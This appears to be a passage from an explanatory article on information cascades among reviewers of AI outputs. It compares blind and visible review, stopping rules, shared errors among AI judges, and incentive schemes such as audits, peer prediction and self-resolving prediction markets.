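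Both halves of the proof sum powers of *t*. Each verdict carries information at least proportional to the cut-off raised to the power α, and because β is larger than α, the total grows fast enough to end wrong runs soon. The chance that a reviewer collects a payment is at most proportional to the cut-off raised to the power α + 1. Because β is smaller than α + 1, these chances have a finite sum, which the planner can make as small as desired by lowering η.

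In the uniform case with β = 1.5 and η = 0.1, the planner pays out less than 0.11 on average over the whole infinite line of reviewers, about a ninth of the value of one right verdict. The total is this small because reviewers almost never take up the offers, even though the offers are large. In a typical line, the millionth reviewer can earn almost the full value of a right verdict by dissenting, but the chance that they will do so is at most three in ten billion.

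The scheme also starts late. With these numbers, even if every reviewer approves, they aren't confident enough for an offer until the 126th reviewer. Lowering η to 0.01 reduces spending to about 0.001, but then the first offer can't come before the 125,001st reviewer. Until the first offer, reviewers make mistakes just as they would without a planner. The expected number of wrong verdicts is finite for each η, but it grows without limit as the planner lowers η to reduce spending.

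Theorem 2 changes how the February result reads. A planner who has to set money aside for every offer, and can't reuse it if nobody claims it, needs an infinite sum, but one who can use unclaimed money for the next offer may need very little. The February version had no separate measure of expenditure and concluded that restoring efficient learning with payments "requires an infinite amount", which a reader could easily have taken to mean that the planner would go bankrupt. Its model also attached the payment to approval alone, so encouraging a rejection meant charging people who approved.

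### Assumptions and open questions

The theorems cover only tail-regular readings, which excludes the important case where readings follow a bell curve whose centre depends on whether the draft is good. In this case, near-conclusive readings are rarer than under any tail exponent. Rosenberg and Vieille showed that learning is inefficient here without intervention, and Hann-Caruthers and colleagues found that it is much slower than learning from the readings themselves. It would be surprising if a planner found such readings easier to deal with, but Brandl and colleagues leave the question open. The theorems also exclude readings of fixed strength, like those in the five-reviewer example.

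Payments may depend only on the disclosed belief and the reviewer's own verdict. The February version argues that letting them also depend on the truth would add nothing, because reviewers respond only to the payment they expect. For example, a bonus of 18 for a correct rejection produces the same cut-off as 0.9 for any rejection. However, in the uniform example with a social belief of 0.99, the bonus for correct rejections costs about twice as much on average.

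The model's payments also don't depend on what later reviewers do. Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, looked for the best outcome when later verdicts count for less than earlier ones. They found that one of the best schemes rewards people whose successor copies them. In their solution, people still herd eventually, but they do so less readily when the planner gives more weight to later people. Theorem 1 doesn't give the cost of such a scheme, because its budget counts only payments fixed before the reviewer decides.

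Brandl and colleagues suggest that a planner might do better by paying reviewers to report their readings, or a blurred version of them, separately from their verdicts. The planner could then learn what a reviewer saw without encouraging a verdict that is probably wrong, which would ease the conflict behind the theorem. They don't work out what such reports would cost or how the planner would ensure that reviewers reported honestly.

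Their measure of success also gives a mistake by the millionth reviewer the same weight as one by the first, which matters for any review line that stops after a handful of verdicts. If later mistakes counted for progressively less, the total would always be finite, and one could compare disclosure rules by that total instead of sorting them into efficient and inefficient. Brandl and colleagues conjecture that something like their main result would still hold. They expect this weighting to strengthen the case for showing the whole record, because hiding it makes early reviewers less accurate so that later ones can be more accurate. They also leave open which disclosure rule leads to the fewest mistakes when learning is efficient anyway, and whether some other rule can always improve on full disclosure.

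## Whether the theorem binds a developer's review line

Hiding verdicts from reviewers can still be worthwhile on most review lines, even though the theorem shows that no disclosure rule and no finite budget makes learning efficient. In the theorem, every reviewer's wrong verdict is a loss, but a developer usually combines the verdicts into one decision about the draft, and only that decision affects anyone. Brandl and colleagues don't discuss review lines or majority votes, so the implications for a developer have to be inferred and calculated from their assumptions.

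### Many verdicts, one decision

If readings are uniform, as in the theorem's simplest case, a reviewer who sees no earlier verdicts is right 75% of the time. Blind review then clearly fails by the theorem's measure, because the thousandth reviewer is still wrong a quarter of the time and the expected number of wrong verdicts grows by one with every four reviewers.

Blind reviewers' verdicts are independent, however, so the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially as reviewers are added. Once there are many reviewers, each additional one cuts that chance by about 13%. Pooling their readings instead of their verdicts would raise the cut to 21%, so reducing each reading to "approve" or "reject" slows the fall but doesn't stop it. The developer doesn't need to pay reviewers to dissent, because they can't see a majority to defer to.

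When reviewers in a line can see earlier verdicts and their readings are uniform, the latest verdict is always the best guess the record supports, so a developer would act on it.

| Reviewers | Blind: majority wrong | Visible: last verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| 25 | 0.34% | at least 1.3% |
| 51 | 0.006% | at least 0.6% |

The minimums in the last column are the chances that every reviewer so far has given the wrong verdict. With 51 reviewers, this outcome alone is about a hundred times as likely as a wrong majority under blind review.

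With five reviewers, the final decision is almost equally accurate whether or not reviewers see earlier verdicts. But seeing them helps each reviewer, so a line of five produces 0.82 wrong verdicts on average when verdicts are visible and 1.25 when they are hidden. Showing the record is better if each verdict matters in itself. If only the final decision matters, showing it doesn't help with five reviewers and makes the decision much less accurate with 25.

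Blind review also helps when the judgement is hard. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a formula for lines in which reviewers toss a coin when the evidence is tied. If each reviewer is right 55% of the time, the line ends up in a correct cascade at most 56.6% of the time, however long it is. The majority of 25 such reviewers working blind would be right about 69% of the time.

All of this assumes that blind reviewers read the draft, which depends on how the developer pays and audits them.

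### Stopping early without showing the verdicts

A developer can hide verdicts from reviewers and still read each one as it arrives, stopping once the evidence is strong enough. With reviewers who are right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, the developer could keep asking new ones until one verdict leads the other by a chosen number.

| Lead at which the developer stops | Decision right | Reviewers needed, on average |
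|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 12.1 |

A fixed panel needs about 25 reviewers to be right 98% of the time, so stopping at a lead of five roughly halves the number of reviews. The first row has the same accuracy as a visible line in which a cascade has formed. A cascade acts as a stopping rule that the developer didn't choose, because the line stops producing evidence at a lead of two. The developer still pays for the later reviews.

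Even a developer with at most five reviewers per draft can save some work by stopping as soon as three verdicts agree. This gives the same majority as asking all five and takes 3.9 reviewers on average. It is slower, though, because the reviewers have to work one after another instead of all at once.

The stopping rule can also reveal earlier verdicts that the interface hides. If a developer sends only rejected drafts to a second reviewer, that reviewer knows the first verdict. A rule that stops review once either verdict leads by a set number is safer, because a ninth reviewer can infer that earlier reviewers disagreed but not which verdict is ahead.

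### When every verdict takes effect

The theorem's way of counting suits work in which reviewers face the same question repeatedly and every wrong verdict does harm. Suppose a platform bans threats, and users start posting a slogan that may or may not be a threat. Moderators must judge the slogan in one post after another. Each decision takes effect at once, so a wrong one either removes a harmless post or leaves a threat online.

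Blind review is a poor choice here. If the moderators' readings are uniform and each decides alone, they get about 250 of the first thousand posts wrong. If each sees only the previous moderator's decision, Rosenberg and Vieille's formula gives about 5.4 wrong decisions. A compromise in which the first 25 moderators decide alone and everyone after them has to follow their majority gives about 9.5 expected mistakes, most of them from the first 25.

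Independent verdicts would settle the question sooner, but each one is a decision that takes effect and has a 25% chance of being wrong, and this conflict underlies the theorem.

A platform can often avoid the problem by collecting verdicts before acting on any of them. For example, it could hold the first post, have 51 moderators judge it blind and apply the majority's answer to the next thousand. The expected number of wrong decisions would then be about 0.06. If the line of posts were endless, the expected number would still be infinite, because a wrong ruling that nobody revisits stays wrong forever, but that doesn't matter for a platform with a finite number of posts. This approach requires 51 reviews and a delay, which may be too long if the post is a threat.

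When the platform can't wait, the theorem limits what the platform can achieve, though the limit may be mild. With uniform readings, the expected number of wrong decisions is only 12.3 after a million posts. That number would grow faster if near-conclusive readings were rarer, as they probably are when moderators disagree about what a rule means.

### Hiding one verdict in a short line

A line of five reviewers can't contain more than five wrong verdicts, so the question of learning in the theorem's sense doesn't arise, but the choice of disclosure rule still matters.

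In Brandl and colleagues' example, each reviewer's reading is right two times in three, except for a very rare reading that is conclusive. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer lowers the chance of a wrong run from about 1/3 to 7/27.

Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer has almost no downside. The second reviewer is right about two times in three whether they see the verdict and copy it or follow their own reading without seeing it. Only the third and later reviewers benefit. If one reading in a hundred is conclusive, a run of wrong verdicts lasts about 100 verdicts before someone ends it, so hiding one verdict reduces the expected number of wrong verdicts from about 33 to about 26.

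If a developer has five reviewers and acts on the last verdict, hiding the first verdict raises the chance of a right decision from 67% to 74%. Hiding all the verdicts and taking the majority raises it to 79%. Hiding only some verdicts is therefore a reasonable compromise when later reviewers need to see others, for example because they have to answer objections.

### Reviewers who differ from the model

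The theorem assumes that reviewers combine all their evidence by Bayes' rule. People in urn experiments gave their own evidence too much weight, and Arieli and colleagues proved that doing so mildly can make learning efficient without any payment. Real reviewers who see earlier verdicts might therefore do better than the theorem allows. They might also do worse, because a reviewer who copies to save effort contributes less than a rational one would.

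AI judges may also be hard to push into a cascade. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate buyers deciding in turn whether to buy a car. The models underreacted to messages that agreed with their beliefs and overreacted to messages that contradicted them, so they needed a stronger record than a Bayesian would before ignoring their own message. The simulation also showed the danger of designing for ideal reviewers, since the policy that was best for Bayesian buyers performed worse on the models than one chosen by another language model.

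Evidence about AI outputs is often stronger in one direction. One crash can prove that a program is faulty, but hardly anything can prove that it has no faults. The main theorem treats both directions alike for simplicity, but Brandl and colleagues note that the impossibility still holds if near-conclusive evidence is too rare in just one direction. In a long line of reviewers who see earlier verdicts, a developer would then have to fear wrong rejections. A reviewer who finds a crash can end a mistaken run of approvals, but few reviewers will have evidence strong enough to end a mistaken run of rejections.

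### A developer who wants approvals

The planner in the theorem wants reviewers to be right, but a developer may want them to approve, because approved outputs let it release a product on time or bill a client. The impossibility result holds whatever the planner wants, since it covers every disclosure rule and every finite budget. Theorem 2 shows that a cheap payment scheme exists, but a developer who profits from approvals has no reason to pay people for rejecting.

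Such a developer could also weaken the readings. In Arghal and colleagues' theoretical model, a planner decides how accurate each person's private evidence will be. The planner can't lie, and everyone knows the accuracy it has chosen. A planner who wants one particular answer sometimes pays to make the evidence less accurate. Once opinion leans toward that answer, the planner sets the accuracy just below the level at which a contrary reading could change anyone's mind.

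This would be easy to do in a review line. If the first reviewer, who is right 70% of the time, approves a draft, the developer could give the second reviewer slightly less time, so that the second reviewer's own reading is right only 69% of the time. Everyone after the first should then approve regardless of their own reading, as in the earlier line that began with its best reviewer, and five approvals would reflect one reading. In simulations where the planner's preferred answer was wrong, this kind of policy reduced the buyers' welfare by 40% to 50%.

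Blind review would block this tactic, because reviewers who see no earlier approvals cannot defer to them, but the developer would have to choose it. A client or regulator who relies on the approvals therefore has reason to ask who sets the disclosure rule and how long each reviewer had.

### What a limited budget can buy

Brandl and colleagues' planner spends money only on rewarding a particular verdict. A developer can also pay for better readings, for example by giving reviewers more time or a tool that finds faults. Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025), in *Observational Learning with a Budget*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between raising the chance that a good item looks good and raising the chance that a bad item looks bad. They measured success by the chance that a visible line ends in a correct cascade.

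If the budget is too small to make either kind perfect, one of two plans is always best. The planner should either spend everything on the kind that is already more accurate, or spend so that the two end up equal. The choice can matter more than the size of the budget:

| Good drafts recognised | Bad drafts recognised | Chance of a correct cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| 70% | 70.1% | 75% |
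| 70% | 80% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% |

A tiny improvement in recognising bad drafts causes a loss of more than nine percentage points. When reviewers recognise good and bad drafts equally well, an approval and a contrary reading cancel exactly, so the second reviewer follows their own reading. After the improvement, reviewers mistakenly approve slightly fewer bad drafts, which makes an approval slightly stronger evidence than a reading of "bad". The second reviewer then approves even a draft they read as bad, so a single approval starts a cascade.

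Real reviewers don't calculate odds exactly, so a developer is unlikely to see such a sudden drop. The third row is more worrying because it shows that a tool can make reviewers much better at spotting faults and yet make the line slightly less accurate, if reviewers see earlier verdicts and the tool doesn't also help them recognise good drafts. Blind review avoids this, because a developer who weighs independent verdicts correctly never loses accuracy when those verdicts improve.

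A temporary subsidy can correct a line that has already settled on the wrong choice. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, studied communities whose members copy one another into giving up on the better of two options. Her subsidy is just large enough to persuade people to choose the better option if their own evidence favours it, but too small to persuade anyone else, so each choice again reveals the person's evidence.

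In the review example with 70% accuracy, suppose the first two reviewers have approved a bad draft and a right verdict is worth 1. A reward for rejecting makes the next verdict informative only if it is between 0.40 and 0.85. With a smaller reward, reviewers still approve regardless of their own judgment. With a larger one, everyone rejects, which is no more informative than everyone approving. The right amount depends on how far approvals lead rejections.

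The payments last for fewer than 4/(2*p* − 1) people on average, where *p* is the accuracy of a reading, and their expected total is at most that number times the value of a right verdict. At 70% accuracy, the payments last for fewer than ten people on average, and their expected total is at most ten times the value of a right verdict. The 4 is how far the lead must shift, from two for the wrong answer to two for the right one.

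This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the readings have a fixed strength and the payer already knows which option is better. A developer who knew the right verdict wouldn't need the reviewers. Ravichandran's second version doesn't assume the payer knows the better option. It covers several groups and draws the size of the subsidy at random, and each group eventually settles on its own right answer with high probability. But for a single group with 70% accuracy, her formula guarantees 95% success only after about 10,000 people. The true number may be far lower, but a developer could get the same evidence from a few blind reviewers without any subsidy.

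Sharing more than verdicts can help even without payments. In *Social Learning with Questions* (Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian, 2018), each person can privately ask the one before them a single yes-or-no question. With well-chosen questions, people in the line eventually learn the truth, even though their readings have a fixed strength. Without the questions, they could stay wrong forever. People inside a cascade use the question to pass along whether a long streak of readings has supported it. If no such streak occurs, someone further down the line has enough reason to break away. Brandl and colleagues' planner can't do this, because it can disclose only what it infers from the verdicts. The method assumes that people answer honestly and follow an agreed list of questions, and it doesn't guarantee that they learn efficiently.

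### Errors that blind reviewers share

The advantage of blind review depends on reviewers making their mistakes independently, which blinding can't guarantee. In the earlier example, one draft in ten fooled every reviewer. With 25 blind reviewers, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time, compared with under 2% if all mistakes were independent. Adding more reviewers would barely help, because the error rate can't fall below the share of drafts that fool everyone.

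A common way to measure the loss is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *r* between pairs,

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A panel is worth its full number of votes when *r* is 0 and only one vote when *r* is 1. For any *r* in between, it is worth at most 1/*r* votes, however large it is.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong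 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli calls this pattern herding, but no judge saw another's verdict, so the pattern came entirely from shared error and hiding verdicts would not reduce it. Five approvals from such judges give a developer only as much evidence as 1.96 independent votes, much like five approvals from people in a cascade.

Two remedies failed. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's worth to 1.93 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous,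 but the panel was worth only 1.99 votes on a separate test with definite answers.

People seem to share fewer errors. In the same study, ten human labels counted for as much as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. At that rate, five people who can't see each other's verdicts would count for roughly three to four. This comparison favours people, because their own majority defined the right answer. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from each item's overall distribution of labels, so the estimate doesn't capture errors that a particular person repeats across items.

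Stopping early makes shared errors more dangerous. A draft that fools every reviewer gets only approvals, so it reaches the required lead in the fewest possible reviews, and the developer spends the least effort checking it.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, designed a stopping method for this problem, which can combine verdicts from people and AI judges. Reviewers don't see one another's verdicts. After each verdict, the method updates the joint probabilities of whether the current label is right and whether a shared bias is at work. It then chooses the option with the lowest expected cost: accept the label, ask for another check, get a new label, send the case to arbitration or leave it unresolved.

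Estimating together whether the label is right and whether reviewers are biased keeps the method from treating repeated approvals as proof. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and there is a 20% chance of a bias that makes reviewers approve a wrong label as often as they would normally approve a right one. A long series of approvals could then mean that the label is right and reviewers are unbiased, or that it is wrong and they are biased. More checks of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, so confidence in the label settles at about 90% (0.56/0.62). A method that assumes independent errors would become practically certain that the label is right, even if it were wrong.

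Escaping a cascade takes a different kind of evidence. In a test with 40 factual claims, Yang and colleagues gave AI checkers a background account that was sometimes false. One account misdated the publication of *The Hobbit* by a day, and the checkers changed a correct label to a wrong one. The method estimated only a 76% chance that the new label was correct, so it sent the case to an arbiter that had not seen the account and looked up its own sources. The arbiter restored the correct label.

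The method made no mistakes on the 40 claims, while a version that ignored shared bias made one. That is weak evidence of greater accuracy, and a fixed sequence of checks that also modelled the bias did equally well at the same cost. All the checkers in this test were AI models. The method needs good estimates of how strongly each kind of check responds to a bias. With lower penalties for mistakes and unresolved cases, it cost more than a simpler version.

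A developer can check whether another approval is worth getting without using the full method, by taking outputs with gold answers and comparing how often later reviewers support the first verdict when it is right and when it is wrong. When Yang and colleagues made this comparison on one set of deliberately difficult comparisons, later AI judgements supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so further agreement gave almost no evidence that the choice was right. In Kohli's data, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of a panel's effective votes.

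## Paying reviewers when the right answer is unknown or rarely checked

A developer can compare verdicts with gold answers to learn whether later reviewers add evidence, but this doesn't give those reviewers a reason to look for any. A reviewer who sees a reliable earlier verdict can repeat it in seconds and will usually be right. A developer who wants reviewers to read the draft has to make reading it pay better than repeating the earlier verdict, often without knowing which verdicts are correct.

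### The price of a careful second look

Suppose the first reviewer's verdicts are right 85% of the time. A second reviewer who reads the draft carefully is right 92% of the time, and reading costs them $2 in time and effort. The developer audits one draft in ten by having an expert work out the correct verdict, and pays the second reviewer a bonus for each audited verdict that was right.

Reading a draft raises the chance of a right verdict by seven percentage points, and only a tenth of the drafts are audited. Each dollar of bonus therefore adds 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.7 cents to a reviewer's expected pay for reading, so the bonus has to be about $286 to cover the $2 cost of reading. Most of the bonus money goes to verdicts that a copier would also have got right. The developer pays an average of $26 per draft (0.10 × 0.92 × $286) to obtain $2 worth of reading. A fine of $286 for each wrong audited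 verdict would create the same incentive and cost a careful reviewer an average of only $2.29 per draft, but few people would take a job on those terms.

If good and bad drafts are equally common, hiding the first verdict lowers the bonus needed to get a reviewer to read the draft. A reviewer who doesn't read can then only guess, so reading raises accuracy from 50% to 92%, and a bonus of $48 is enough. But if 85% of drafts are good, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 85% of the time, and the bonus needed is again $286.

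The developer can also plant wrong verdicts for reviewers to catch. Suppose 5% of drafts come with a planted verdict, and a careful reader catches 80% of these while a copier catches none. Each dollar of bonus per catch then adds 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 cents per draft to a careful reader's expected pay, so $50 per catch is enough, and the average payment is $2 per draft instead of $26. Planting is cheaper because copying always fails on a planted mistake, whereas the copier and the careful reader usually give the same verdict on an ordinary audited draft.

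If the bonus rewards only catches, however, a reviewer can earn $2.50 per draft by contradicting every earlier verdict without reading anything, because this catches all the planted mistakes. The developer can prevent this by including another 5% of drafts whose earlier verdict is known to be right and deducting the amount of the bonus each time a reviewer contradicts one, so that contradicting everything earns nothing. If careful readers wrongly contradict 8% of the right verdicts, the bonus has to rise to about $56.

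Planting also has drawbacks that the arithmetic doesn't include. It motivates reviewers only if they know about it, so the developer has to announce that some earlier verdicts are false. The announcement makes the practice less deceptive, but each planted verdict still misrepresents what a colleague or an AI judge concluded. Reviewers also have reason to trust the genuine verdicts a little less. With 5% planted, the share of displayed verdicts that are right falls from 85% to about 81%, and reviewers who overreact will overturn correct verdicts. Under blind review, the developer can plant faulty drafts instead, which requires no false verdicts.

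*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of check for people who compare AI answers. A company hides questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and pays a bonus to annotators who do well on them. The hidden questions need clear answers and should look like the rest. Adding more of them helps less than one might expect, because annotators can reduce their effort until they barely pass, so some bonuses still depend on luck. In the model, going from 25 to 100 hidden questions reduces the variance in who gets the bonus by a factor of only about 2.4.

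Liu and colleagues choose the hidden questions by taking the cases where a reward model, an AI system trained to predict which answer people will prefer, is most certain. This suits annotators who work alone. But if reviewers can see an AI judge's verdict, copying it is probably safest in these cases, so a reviewer who copied every verdict might pass.

### Paying for a good prediction

Many judgements have no gold answer, and having an expert check even one draft in ten may be too expensive. Reviewers could instead be paid for agreeing with one another, but Hung and Plott's participants copied when part of their pay depended on matching the majority. Paying for agreement also discourages unusual reports when reviewers can't see each other's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose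 record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if her pay depends on agreement, she will keep her complaint to herself. The paper compares this to an information cascade.

Their remedy, published in 2005, is *peer prediction*. The developer uses each reviewer's report to predict the report of another reviewer, the *reference reviewer*, and pays the first reviewer according to how accurate the prediction is. Reviewers only have to report what they found.

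In their example, adapted here to drafts, half of the drafts are good. Reviewers read a good draft as good 85% of the time and a bad one as good 45% of the time, perhaps because the faults are easy to miss. A reviewer who has just read a draft as bad still expects the next person to read it as good with 54% probability. If reviewers earn $1 for agreeing with the next person, this reviewer can expect to earn 54 cents by falsely reporting "good" and 46 cents by honestly reporting "bad".

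Under peer prediction, the developer uses a reviewer's report to calculate the probability that the reference reviewer will report "good". This probability is 71% after a report of "good" and 54% after "bad". The reviewer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the reference reviewer's actual report. The payments below add $2 to each score, which keeps the payments positive without changing the incentives.

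| Reviewer reports | Pay if the reference reports "good" | Pay if the reference reports "bad" | Expected pay for a reviewer who read the draft as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $1.66 | $0.76 | $1.24 |
| "Bad" | $1.38 | $1.23 | $1.31 |

The reviewer now earns seven cents more by reporting honestly, because a false "good" amounts to a confident prediction that the reviewer doesn't believe. A reviewer who thought the draft was good also earns more by saying so.

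It takes less money to get reviewers to report honestly than to get them to put in effort. A reviewer who reports "good" without reading earns on average 2.4 cents less than one who reads and reports honestly. Miller and colleagues point out that the developer can multiply every score by the same number without weakening the incentive to be honest. To cover $2 worth of reading, that number has to be about 83, which widens the gap between the best and worst payments from 90 cents to about $75.

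A more serious problem is that reviewers can earn more if they all ignore the drafts. If everyone always reports "good", each person earns $1.66 per draft, compared with an average of $1.37 when everyone reads and reports honestly. Someone who reports "bad" while everyone else reports "good" earns $1.38, so nobody gains by switching alone. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that when two people answer a single yes-or-no question, any such scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

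*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed asking people to give their own answer and predict the others' answers. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of reviewers reject a draft when the group had predicted 20%, rejection scores well even though most reviewers approved. This removes the bias towards consensus, but the original version guarantees honesty only with very many respondents, so it is of little use to a panel of five.

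### Agreement beyond what habit explains

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) fixes the scheme by comparing reviewers across several drafts. A reviewer earns 1 for agreeing with the reference reviewer on the same draft, minus the rate at which their reports would agree on *different* drafts. Two reviewers who approve everything earn nothing, because they agree on different drafts as often as on the same one.

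The table gives the average reward when both people behave the same way. Half of the drafts are good, and honest readings are right 70% of the time.

| What both reviewers do | Agree on the same draft | Agree on different drafts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copy a displayed verdict that approves half of the drafts | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

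Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that in their model no equilibrium pays reviewers more than the one in which everyone makes a full effort and reports honestly. The reward must still be large enough to cover that effort. If the reward is 0.08 per draft, the developer has to multiply it by $25 to cover $2 worth of reading. If 90% of drafts are good, the multiplier rises to $69, because honest reviewers then agree more often by chance, which lowers the reward.

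The bottom row falls outside their model, in which a person who makes no effort can only guess. A displayed verdict changes from draft to draft, so the subtraction doesn't remove the agreement that comes from copying it. Copying then earns six times as much as honest reading. If the displayed verdict is right 85% of the time, a reviewer who reads honestly while the reference reviewer copies earns 0.14, instead of the 0.50 they would earn by copying too.

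Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness is general. Their example is peer grading, where students can base grades on an essay's length or spelling without reading it properly. When people share a signal that takes no effort to read, no scheme that relies only on their reports, and works without information about how their readings are distributed, can guarantee that honest work pays best. The paper doesn't discuss visible verdicts, but a visible verdict is such a signal.

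They recommend a simpler scheme that compares some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pays a flat amount for the rest. They prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted evaluations than the known peer-prediction schemes would need to make honest work the best-paid equilibrium. For example, suppose everyone approves the longer half of the drafts, length is unrelated to quality, and one reviewer who read the drafts instead would be right 70% of the time. If reviewers earn $1 for matching a trusted check and Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward on the other drafts, that reviewer gains by reading only if the checks cover more than 71% of drafts. If reviewers earn a flat amount on the other drafts, the reviewer can gain with any share of checks, provided the bonus for a match is large enough.

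Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, dismiss random checks as very wasteful. The $286 bonus shows why, but it is that large because reviewers are shown a good verdict they can copy or because most drafts are good. Peer prediction has trouble in both situations too.

### What the reference reviewer has seen

Peer prediction can work when reviewers report in turn and see earlier reports. In Miller and colleagues' sequential version, the developer updates the probability that the draft is good after each report and uses it to score the next reviewer. Reviewers report what they found in the draft rather than the verdict they now believe. After two reports of "good", a third reviewer who reads the draft as bad expects the fourth to read it as good 65% of the time. If paid for agreement, the third reviewer would earn on average 29 cents per dollar more by falsely reporting "good", but under the logarithmic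 score they still earn 6 cents more by reporting honestly. In principle no cascade forms, because each report still reveals what that reviewer found.

This works only if the reference reviewer also reports an independent reading. If they see the first reviewer's report and copy it, the two reports always match, and the payments in the earlier table are $1.66 for two "good" reports and $1.23 for two "bad" ones. The first reviewer then reports "good" whatever they read. Anchoring would cause a similar problem, because the model assumes that earlier reports don't change what the next reviewer finds.

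It is safest to hide a reviewer's report from the reference reviewer until both have reported. The reviewer can see earlier reports if the developer accounts for them in the scoring. But if the reference reviewer has seen the same reports, both can repeat them.

Another problem is that the last reviewer has no successor to predict, and so has no reason to read the output or be honest. The second-to-last reviewer then has no reliable report to predict and loses the incentive too, as does each earlier reviewer in turn, back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this with "rings". In a line of ten, the developer scores the eighth reviewer against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, and hides all three reports until everyone in the ring has finished. A panel of three to five people can form a single ring, which is the same as blind review because nobody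 sees another verdict before giving their own.

Smith and colleagues (2021) use a scheme that rewards people when their successors follow them, and they deliberately let the next person see the verdict. Ideally, the planner would pay each person for the value of the information their verdict gives to later people, but that value depends on the truth, which the planner doesn't know. The planner therefore uses the successor's verdict as indirect evidence of the truth.

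Suppose a developer wants to pay $1 for approving a good draft and nothing for approving a bad one. Suppose also that, after seeing an approval, the next reviewer approves 80% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. The developer can pay the first reviewer $1.40 for an approval if the next reviewer also approves, and charge them $0.60 if the next reviewer rejects. The first reviewer then earns an average of $1 for approving a good draft (0.8 × $1.40 − 0.2 × $0.60) and zero for approving a bad one (0.3 × $1.40 − 0.7 × $0.60).

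Such payments resemble agreement pay, but the amounts depend on the record so far, and a reviewer who dissents is also rewarded if the next reviewer dissents. Smith and colleagues liken the scheme to academic credit for citations. The scheme works only if later reviewers still use their own evidence. If the next reviewer approves 80% of good drafts and 75% of bad ones, the payment becomes $5 and the charge $15. If the next reviewer always copies, no amounts work, because that reviewer's verdict no longer depends on the draft. The developer also has to know how accurate reviewers are at each point, which is difficult when it can't check most verdicts.

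### A line that ends at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a scheme for reports that everyone can see. People take turns stating the probability that the answer to a question is yes, and after each report the organiser ends the process with a small fixed probability. Nobody knows in advance who will be last. The final report stands in for the truth, and earlier people are paid for moving the probability towards it. If a reviewer changes the probability from *q*₀ to *q*, and the final report is *r*, the payment is

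*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

Suppose the current probability that a draft is good is 50%, and the final report will be 90%. With a scale of $1, a reviewer who moves it to 70% earns 25 cents, and one who moves it to 30% loses 43 cents. Repeating the 50% earns nothing, so a group of reviewers who all repeat it also earns nothing.

The final person is a good reference because they have seen all the earlier reports and evidence that the reviewer didn't have. If the final person has too little of this extra evidence, reviewers have reason to mislead. A reviewer whose report will influence the final person may exaggerate, because confident agreement pays more. If the final person can't see the report, the reviewer may instead shift it towards what everyone believed at the start.

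Both temptations weaken as more independent readings follow. If each reading yields only "good" or "bad" and is right 70% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula guarantees honesty when at least six reviewers come later in the line. The threshold is also six at accuracies of 60% and 90%. The last six reviewers receive a flat fee because too few readings follow theirs. In a line of five, everyone would get the flat fee and nobody would have a financial reason to read. A developer would need 26 reviewers per draft to have an average of 20 on performance pay.

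Srinivasan and colleagues leave the effort of reading to future work, but that effort could bring back the problem of copying. If the final report is close to the truth, an honest 70% reading earns an average of 8.2 cents per dollar of scale when the current figure is 50%, but only 1.6 cents when it is 95%. To cover $2 worth of reading, the developer would have to raise the scale from $24 to $125. Reviewers who expect it to stay at $24 would stop reading and repeat the current figure. The proof also assumes that readings are independent given the truth. If the same mistake fooled most reviewers, it would determine the final report, and everyone who moved towards it would earn money.

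### Results with people and AI models

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Participants played a repeated game for peer-prediction payments and learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. Without peer prediction, most people were consistently truthful, so participants seem to have learned from the payments to game a task that they would otherwise have done honestly.

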